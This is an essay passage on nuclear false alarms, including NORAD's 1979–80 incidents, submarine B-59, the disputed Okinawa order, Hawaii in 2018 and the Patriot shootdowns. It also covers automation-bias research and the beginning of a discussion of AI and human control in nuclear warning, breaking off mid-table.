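The United States had several false alarms in the few years before Petrov's, and declassified memos about them record who saw what, and when, in far more detail than anything published about the Soviet alarm. Three other cases also help show how people behave under such pressure: a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo in October 1962, a disputed story about American missile crews on Okinawa that same week, and a public alert in Hawaii in 2018.

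American staff dealt with a possible attack by telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Pentagon and a reserve command post in Maryland compared what they could see. A threat assessment conference brought in senior officers and could trigger protective steps, such as launching airborne command posts. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one.

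### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the warning display at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and the computer passed it on to the other command centres. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo. It is attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a covering note by Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser. Brown admitted that the NORAD staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. They began the checks for a mass raid, and an officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference.

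SAC and the Pentagon received some satellite and radar data directly, without going through NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the data were inconsistent with a real attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine missiles, but the radars had detected none. Brown wrote that the conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure different intervals.

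By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher level of alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better information, but he also wanted to reassure the president. Bomber crews did board their aircraft in June 1980, so later writers may have combined the two events.

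A famous story about this alarm is probably wrong too. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. In his account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom told him it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) repeats the story. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), puts the November alarm in mid-morning. Gates's story fits 3 June 1980 better, because that alarm began at about 2:26 a.m., the reported number of missiles jumped similarly, and Odom was listening to the conference. It is unclear whether Odom rang Brzezinski that night.

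NORAD was testing software on its warning computer when the simulated attack crossed into the live display, in a way that engineers could not reproduce. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests and had been refused the money. Press reports incorrectly blamed someone for loading the wrong tape.

Brown praised the staff as a group for acting "responsibly and with good judgment". Carter was less satisfied and wrote on the memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately", according to the US State Department's *National Security Policy*. Brzezinski's deputy called Brown's explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball". Brezhnev had already complained that nobody told the president at the time. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, but Carter's note suggests it was justified.

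### What it felt like to be on the line

These memos contain very little about how anyone felt. Brown mentioned only "natural stress". The best description comes from Odom, who joined a threat assessment conference by telephone at four in the morning on 3 October 1979. Odom (1979) reported in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three West Coast radars had detected, with high confidence, a submarine missile due to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had actually picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

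According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call was "chilling" and made him wonder how to use his remaining four or five minutes. He wrote this the same day, so his account is much less likely than Petrov's interviews to be distorted by memory. Odom was only listening, while other officers had to judge the radar data, and having that task may have made the minutes easier or harder for them to bear.

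### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command centres by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In May 1980 a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May the screen at SAC showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. The screen in Maryland showed 9,000, which stray 2s could not have produced. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began looking for the fault.

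The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. The times below come from Brown's memo to Carter (US Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980), Hart and Goldwater's report, and a NORAD chronology (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980). These sources differ slightly on some of the times.

| Minutes after first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds; SAC calls NORAD, which has detected none |
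| 2 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| About 4 | SAC's screen clears; crews shut down engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference; the screen then shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed |
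| 24 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Air Force staff told the senators that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different centres were seeing different numbers. The screen layout helped officers see that there were no sensor warnings, because these would have appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it never showed the false missiles. This also meant that NORAD could not see what its computer was sending to everyone else.

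Staff dismissed the realistic simulated attack of 1979 in minutes, but the June 1980 episode lasted over half an hour even though its numbers were nonsense. Procedure seems to explain the difference. In June, officers stayed on the line while they tried to find the source of the data. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the higher-level conference "as a way of terminating the incident", to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. However, the conference itself led the Pacific Command to launch an aircraft, which took off after NORAD had assessed the data as false.

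SAC reacted quickly partly because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, even an ambiguous one, since aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines had no irreversible consequences. The rule looked worse on 6 June, when NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and SAC sent its crews running to their aircraft again, three days after learning that the screen could not be trusted. A program that NORAD had installed to catch the error failed to stop it. NORAD rejected the data at once and the conference ended within four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that the president's airborne command post did not move this time.

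The Air Force then told SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. NORAD changed the test message so it no longer looked like an attack, and added a screen showing what it was sending out. These changes gave staff better evidence and removed an instruction to act before looking at it. This probably helped more than telling them to use better judgement.

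Opinions differ on how dangerous the alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because the staff had corrected the machine's mistake. GAO, Congress's auditing office, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", and put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million. Its earlier report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, blamed poor management and unsuitable computers. The two assessments of the danger are compatible if GAO's "premature reactions" meant bomber take-offs and not missile launches. Sagan raised an objection that is harder to answer, arguing that officers might have been jumpier if the alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Brown worried instead that after so many false alarms somebody would ignore a real one.

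### The submarine B-59, October 1962

The crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 had no second set of sensors to check and nobody to call. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that the Soviet Union sent towards Cuba at the start of October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October, near the peak of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans, who did not know about the torpedo, trapped B-59 with destroyers and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Each charge was about as powerful as a hand grenade. The US government had told the Soviet government what this signal meant, but the submarine's officers apparently never heard.

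Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, described the conditions decades later. The submarine was built for northern waters, and its compartments were hotter than 45°C. Carbon dioxide was building up and men were fainting. The batteries were nearly flat, and the crew had lost contact with Moscow. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that war might already have started, and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then calmed down. After talking to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, he decided to surface.

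Orlov described Savitsky recovering his temper and consulting two colleagues, but did not report what each man said. Popular accounts turn this into a vote in which Arkhipov alone refused. The claim that all three men had to agree before the submarine could fire comes from later retellings, and surviving officers disagreed about what their orders on the torpedo were. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, doubted that Savitsky came close to using it. In any case, Savitsky had a strong practical reason to surface, because he could not stay down much longer without power.

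In his own account, given at a conference in 1997, Arkhipov said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with dazzling searchlights and fired their guns nearby. He suggested that a blinded and shocked captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack, dived and fired back. According to the historian Serhii Plokhy's reconstruction in *Nuclear Folly* (2021), Savitsky did order a dive, but Arkhipov stopped it when he noticed that an American ship was signalling an apology.

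Both dangers could have been real, and either way a senior colleague who stayed calm probably helped. Arkhipov had lived through a reactor accident on the submarine K-19 the year before, which may have given him composure and authority. B-59 is the clearest case in which severe physical strain affected people in charge of a nuclear weapon. But the evidence comes from a few men's memories more than thirty years later, and Savitsky left no published account. Officers from the four submarines recalled that their superiors at home were angry with them for letting the Americans find the boats.

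### The claimed launch order on Okinawa

In 2015 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *The Okinawa Missiles of October* by Aaron Tovish, based on the recollections of John Bordne, a former Air Force missile technician. Bordne said that in the early hours of 28 October 1962 his crew received a coded order to launch its nuclear cruise missiles, and that the codes matched. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at the site, was suspicious because he would have expected such an order to come at the highest level of alert, and American forces were one step below it. Most of the targets on his list were also outside the Soviet Union.

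According to Bordne, Bassett telephoned the operations centre and asked it either to raise the alert level or to cancel the launch. A lieutenant in charge of other missiles wanted to launch them, so Bassett sent two armed men to shoot him if he tried. The centre then cancelled the order. If Bordne's account is true, it is an unusual case of a launch officer who had a reason to doubt an authentic order and acted on that doubt.

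Bordne's story may well be untrue, and it is too weak to use as evidence of how launch crews behave. Later in 2015 the military newspaper Stars and Stripes quoted other veterans of the same missile group who rejected it. They had never heard of such an order, and they thought the launch procedures made Bordne's version impossible. Bassett had died in 2011. A Japanese journalist found another veteran who supported parts of the account, but he would not give his name. No published log, order or court-martial record confirms it. Colleagues might not have heard about a secret event at one site on one night, but Bordne said that the officer who sent the order was court-martialled, and a court-martial should have left some trace.

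### Hawaii, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a message that a ballistic missile was on its way and that people should take shelter. It ended, "This is not a drill." No sensor had detected a missile. A warning officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent the alert after mistaking a drill for an attack.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published its findings that April. The night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill at the shift change. The day supervisor knew a drill was planned but thought it was only for the night shift, so nobody was properly supervising the day staff. The night supervisor rang them, pretending to be from the military's Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. It began and ended with "exercise" repeated three times, but it also included "this is not a drill", which was not in the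 approved script.

The other officers on duty understood that it was a drill. The officer at the computer wrote in a statement that he heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for a test, and he clicked yes. No second person had to approve the message.

Pacific Command confirmed to the agency within about three minutes that there had been no launch. Staff cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not tell people who had already received it that it was false. The agency had never prepared a correction, and its staff spent time working out whether they needed federal approval to send one. Posts on social media corrected the alert first, and the correction reached phones at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

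A state inquiry led by Bruce Oliveira, a retired brigadier general, was much more critical of the officer. It found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before, that colleagues had been uneasy about him for years, and that he froze afterwards while someone else cancelled the alert. The agency dismissed him, and its head resigned. The officer told reporters anonymously that February that he had been completely sure the attack was real and had done what he was trained to do. He disputed the account of his past performance and said he felt terrible, was struggling to eat and sleep, and had received death threats.

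The state had an interest in blaming one man, who had his own interest in blaming the drill, and the facts partly support both accounts. His colleagues heard the same recording and understood it, so the mistake was not inevitable. But if supervisors knew that he confused drills with emergencies, they were reckless to let him send an alert to over a million people by himself, and a surprise drill with the wrong script was a bad way to test him.

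### Comparing the cases

| Case | What staff saw or heard | Time | What they could check | What they did | Evidence of stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American centres, November 1979 | A realistic mass attack | 6 to 8 minutes to reject it | Satellites and radars | Launched fighters and an airborne command post | One phrase in an official memo |
| American centres, 3 June 1980 | Changing, random numbers | 2 minutes to first alert, 32 to close the conference | Satellites, radars and each other's screens | Readied bombers and launched an airborne command post | The senators noted "an air of confusion" |
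| B-59, October 1962 | Explosions, then low-flying aircraft | Hours under pursuit, seconds on the surface | Almost nothing | Surfaced without firing | Heat, bad air and fainting, recalled decades later |
| Okinawa, October 1962 (disputed) | A coded launch order | Unclear | The alert level and a telephone call | Did not launch | One man's recollection |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | A drill that sounded real | About 2 minutes | Colleagues and Pacific Command | Alerted the public | The officer's own account, mostly of the aftermath |

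Staff did best when they had evidence from sources that the fault could not affect. In 1979 and 1980, satellite and radar data contradicted the computer warnings almost at once, and several centres could compare their information. Under those conditions, an ordinary officer following the checks could reach the right answer, and the records do not credit any one person with preventing a disaster. Petrov had to decide with much less information.

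Staff did not always check a warning before acting, even when they could. The officer in Hawaii could have asked the person beside him. SAC's duty officer could have looked at the direct sensor data on 6 June, but his instructions were to alert the bombers first. In both places, planners had decided that losing a few minutes would do more harm than a false alert, and had given one person the power to act quickly. The American system limited the harm by letting that person take only steps that others could reverse.

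The cases provide much less evidence about stress. The men on B-59 suffered most and did not fire. The officer in Hawaii made the wrong decision with complete confidence, and his distress came largely afterwards. These cases don't show that stress is harmless, because nobody measured it and the people involved differed in too many other ways.

The known cases are also a selective sample. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by its own computers, though it guessed there were two or three a year. The alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed secret until 2012, and other governments have released far less. The public therefore knows mainly about alarms that lasted long enough to alert forces, leaked to the press or involved someone later celebrated as a hero. Most of the others were probably uneventful, but some could have been more serious than the known cases.

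Every known alarm ended without nuclear war, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. If each had carried a 53 per cent chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about one time in 20. They also count 147 lower-level conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. If each of those had carried a 2 per cent chance of disaster, the probability of all 147 ending safely would also have been about one in 20. Nobody thinks the risks were that high, but that judgment rests on knowledge of the procedures and sensors, because the run of good outcomes is too short to prove it. There is also a selection effect, since people could only be counting these outcomes if none had been a nuclear war.

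No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so all these cases show whether staff can reject a false warning, but not how often the same people would recognise a real one.

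## Why people accept or dismiss automated warnings

In most of these false alarms, a computer reported an attack and an officer had to decide how much to trust it. Psychologists have studied similar decisions since the 1990s, mainly in aviation and medicine. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes two kinds of error that result, omission and commission. An early-warning officer would make an omission error by overlooking a real launch because no siren had sounded, and a commission error by confirming a false alarm as an attack.

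People can also trust a machine too little, like a householder who takes the battery out of an oversensitive smoke detector. Researchers call this disuse, and false alarms often cause it, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes. A related term, algorithm aversion, means preferring one's own judgement despite evidence that a computer does better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) classes the *Vincennes* shootdown as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected a correct identification of the airliner. A warning officer who has seen ten false alarms could similarly dismiss a correct warning of a real attack.

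### Flight-task experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method in detail. Eighty students did simplified flying tasks on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

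The session contained 100 events that needed attention. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a false instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed only 3 per cent, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its false instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of the 39 students in this part of the analysis followed none of them.

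Despite these errors, the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, an average of 88.7 out of 100 against 83.7 for the others, because the aid helped them with the 88 events it handled properly. An airline might reasonably fit such an aid, but in nuclear warning one error could matter more than thousands of correct responses, so a better average would be a poor reason to trust the system.

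The students did not obey because they thought the aid was nearly perfect. They put its reliability at about 82 per cent, when it was really 94 per cent. Skitka suggests that people tend to take the road of least effort, and these students had a joystick task that demanded constant attention. Those who thought the aid had made more mistakes tended to make fewer themselves, which would make sense if noticing an error made them check more often. (A correlation among 39 people can't show which came first.)

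Professional pilots made errors similar to those of the students, who had little reason to try hard in a mock flying task. In a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, even though they then wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

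In a later experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would reduce errors. Half of the crews had one member and half had two, and for half of the crews the computer added the word "verify" to its instructions. Neither change reduced errors of either kind, and telling students that they must check every instruction did not reliably help. The second crew member also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might have caught more errors. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on a second officer to catch a computer's mistake when both officers are looking at the same screen.

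### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten identifications, with 10 seconds for each easier one and 7 seconds for each harder one.

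After most answers, participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training. Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. They did so slightly more often in the harder rounds, but these had both a shorter time limit and a better-hidden aircraft, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

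Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in how much people already knew about AI. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more also know its limits.

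That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the switching rates. Changing an answer is right when the first answer was wrong and the advice is correct, so a low switching rate could reflect either good judgement or stubbornness. Separate accuracy figures give the conclusion some support. Among people who had done badly during practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. But few participants had a strong background in AI, and an online game cannot show how a trained officer would treat a warning.

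In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This counts against the idea that people trained to obey military orders also defer to machines. However, the cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, and they may have differed from the public in ways other than training. They also had not spent years on watch with a computer that was nearly always right.

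### Newer AI advisers and time pressure

Experiments with newer AI systems have also found that advice improves average performance but leads people to change some correct answers to wrong ones. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first, then repeated the task with AI advice at least two weeks later. Half of the images in each session had a time limit. The experts did better overall with the AI, but in about 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing bad advice.

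Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, though with only 28 participants, the study could have missed a modest increase. It did make the experts rely more on the AI, and when bad advice misled them, their answers were further from the truth. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Other research on time pressure is inconsistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept AI advice when they had longer to decide. The effect of a deadline probably depends on whether people see the computer's advice before or after forming their own view, because a hurried person may have no time to check the advice or to reconsider a first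 impression. In a warning centre the alarm usually comes first, so a hurried officer may be more likely to accept it.

Higher stakes can make people more careful if they have time. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses faster with AI support than without it, but a high-stakes group took longer over the AI's suggestions than a low-stakes group. The two groups expressed similar trust in the AI. The stakes of a nuclear warning are far higher than those of any experiment, but staff have little extra time to assess it.

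In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI more when it gave explanations written by a large language model, but much of the increase came on questions where the AI was wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. People also rely on an AI less if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. A warning centre could therefore show staff the satellite picture before the computer's assessment, though that would use up some of the few minutes they have.

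The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment, conducted outside a laboratory, in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

Some evidence also suggests that the usual experiments overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. Warning staff are experts and have a stake in the outcome, so they may check more carefully than online workers. But the pilots in the engine-fire experiment were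 also experts, and a false attack warning is much harder to check than a label.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F-18, killing three airmen.

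The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On the Patriot crew's screen, it appeared to be coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, killing both men on board the Tornado.

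The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several reasons for the mistake. The battery's computer used a very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile, which its programmers had based on weapons from all over the world and not just Iraq's. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded one of the coalition's identification codes. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

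After that incident, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare to fire, but the units under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on the F-18.

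John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, traces the accidents to decisions the Army made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake. Patriot operated in much more crowded skies, and its early instructions told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army came to rely on automation after Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this reliance would cause trouble, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' experience and training.

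Hawley gives several reasons why the operators did not step in. They believed the system was reliable, and their commanders encouraged that belief. Their training consisted largely of set drills, which did not prepare them to question an unusual track. They also spent most of their time watching the machine work, so when it went wrong they had to work out what was happening from scratch. An Army general described the problem to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and David Blackhurst described life in a Minuteman launch centre in almost the same way. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the rules on human control.

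The Tornado case fits this explanation well, and the British inquiry independently criticised the crew's training to trust the system. But the crew had very little information that they could have used to recognise the computer's error, so even a sceptical crew might have fired. The F-18 case is less clearly automation bias, because the officer at headquarters gave an order without realising or remembering how the machines would act on it. An Army board thought there was enough evidence to call off the interceptor after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley considers the board's view hindsight. He had been warning the Army for years, so he has an interest in seeing the accidents as proof that he was right, but he also did not invent his explanation afterwards.

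The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then went to the other extreme and barred the units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Attacking missiles can arrive before a unit has time to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the units needed to stop. The Army later taught operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar errors still happen in tests when events depart from the script. He still supports extensive automation against a large missile attack, which could overwhelm people trying to approve each shot.

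### How likely an alarm is to be real

A warning officer's trust should depend on more than how well the system detects attacks. If attacks are extremely rare, even a good system may produce many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that:

- *a* is the number of attacks expected per year
- *d* is the share of attacks that the system detects
- *f* is the number of false alarms per year

The chance that a given alarm is real is then *a* × *d* / (*a* × *d* + *f*).

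In an invented example, one attack occurs every thousand years (*a* = 0.001), and the warning system detects 95 per cent of attacks (*d* = 0.95) and gives one false alarm every two years (*f* = 0.5). Over 100,000 years, the system would detect 95 of 100 attacks and give 50,000 false alarms, so only 0.19 per cent of its 50,095 alarms would be real. If better engineering cut false alarms to one a century (*f* = 0.01), there would be 1,000 false alarms over the same period, and 8.7 per cent of all alarms would be real.

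A crisis makes an alarm more likely to be real, even if the equipment stays the same. If the risk of attack rose to the equivalent of one every 20 years (*a* = 0.05), the chance that an alarm was real would be 8.7 per cent with the poor system and 83 per cent with the good one.

The number of missiles on the screen matters too. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five. If 2 per cent of real attacks and half of all false alarms would appear as about five missiles, we can include this evidence by multiplying *a* × *d* by 0.02 and *f* by 0.5, then recalculating the chance.

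| Situation | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance if it shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.5 | 0.19% | 0.008% |
| Normal times | 0.01 | 8.7% | 0.38% |
| Crisis | 0.5 | 8.7% | 0.38% |
| Crisis | 0.01 | 83% | 16% |

On these numbers, an officer with the poor system could dismiss a five-missile alarm with great confidence, even in a crisis. With the good system in a crisis, the chance of a real attack would be about 16 per cent, which is too high for any officer to ignore. This result depends heavily on the assumption that few real attacks would begin with so few missiles. If 20 per cent of them began with about five, perhaps aimed at the country's leaders, the chance would rise from 16 to 66 per cent.

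Nobody knows the values of *a*, *d* or *f*, and *a* is especially uncertain because no country has ever launched such an attack. The false-alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, if staff lowered the threshold for reporting a launch. The calculation is useful mainly for showing that the same alarm can be far more or less credible depending on the political situation and the system's past errors. An officer may therefore be right to doubt every alarm from a poor system, and believing most alarms from a good one is not necessarily automation bias.

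### How reliability affects doubt

This is a problem for anyone who hopes that another officer like Petrov will catch the next mistake. Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system was new and had faults, although he gave conflicting accounts of how much he distrusted it. An officer with a much better system would have less reason to doubt it, so the same sensible reasoning could lead that officer to believe a rare false warning.

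Such an officer would also have less practice. With one false alarm every two years, staff at a warning centre would see about five in a decade and could learn what they looked like. With one a century, they would have about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any in a decade. The remaining errors would probably also be stranger, because engineers would already have fixed the known faults, as Soviet programmers did with reflections after 1983.

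Experiments support the idea that people check a system less when it is reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Hawley saw the same effect in the Army as a whole, which success in 1991 made complacent about Patriot. Neither case involved a system that might fail once in a century, and no experiment could last long enough to test one.

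A strong reply is that a better system gives fewer false alarms. Suppose the poor system gives one every two years, and staff wrongly believe one in 20. They would then pass on a false report of an attack once every 40 years on average. If the good system gives only one false alarm a century, it would be safer even if staff lost all their doubt and believed every alarm.

The better system would be more dangerous only if the loss of doubt outweighed a fifty-fold fall in false alarms. That could happen if staff had been extremely good at spotting the old system's mistakes. If they had believed only one in 100 of its false alarms, they would have passed on a false report once every 200 years. With the better system, they would pass on false reports more often than that if they believed more than half of its false alarms. The record gives some support to the idea that staff were that good, since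 they eventually rejected every known false alarm of a nuclear attack. But there are too few documented cases to tell whether they would believe closer to one in 20 or one in 100.

A good system also makes staff less likely to ignore a real attack, a danger that worried Harold Brown after the American false alarms. The argument for better sensors is therefore strong as long as everyone above the warning staff behaves as before. It would be weaker if leaders who trusted their sensors more became more willing to launch before the first explosion.

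Armed forces can keep their staff sceptical even of a good system by running drills in which the computer is wrong and by teaching them about the errors people make when they rely on automation. In Skitka's experiment with crews, students who had learned about omission and commission errors obeyed an average of 2.6 of six false instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. However, they missed just as many of the events that the computer failed to report.

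## AI in nuclear warning and the conditions for useful human control

The computer behind Petrov's alarm followed rules that programmers had written, so they could look for the faulty step afterwards and correct it. A machine-learning system derives its own rules from many examples, and even its designers may not be able to explain a particular answer. Most of what people now call AI works this way, including large language models. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have said much less about whether a machine may assess the warnings that inform that decision.

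### What governments say they use AI for

No nuclear-armed state appears to have confirmed publicly that a machine-learning system evaluates its missile warnings. The United States has been the most open about its intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions.

Outside accounts differ on how far AI has entered nuclear command. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to build AI into nuclear command systems, and that the Pentagon hopes to gain a "decision advantage". Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The association's factsheet, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, is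 more cautious. It describes AI as entering all military operations, "including potentially" nuclear command, and this wording fits the public evidence better.

Armed forces do use AI in other work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pentagon announcement in December 2025 of the AI platform GenAI.mil, and a Washington Post report in March 2026 that the language model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Neither is evidence that AI is used in missile warning. But if an analyst used a language model to summarise intelligence during a crisis, the summary could affect how officers interpret an alarm an hour later.

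Some possible uses of AI carry much less risk. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) mentions planning and predictive maintenance, which means forecasting when a part will fail. A wrong forecast about a pump, for example, might waste a few hours of a technician's time.

### What governments have promised

The main commitments cover different parts of the chain from sensor to launch. Their wording comes from the Arms Control Association's factsheet, except for the UN resolution.

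| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover the analysis of warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not explicitly |
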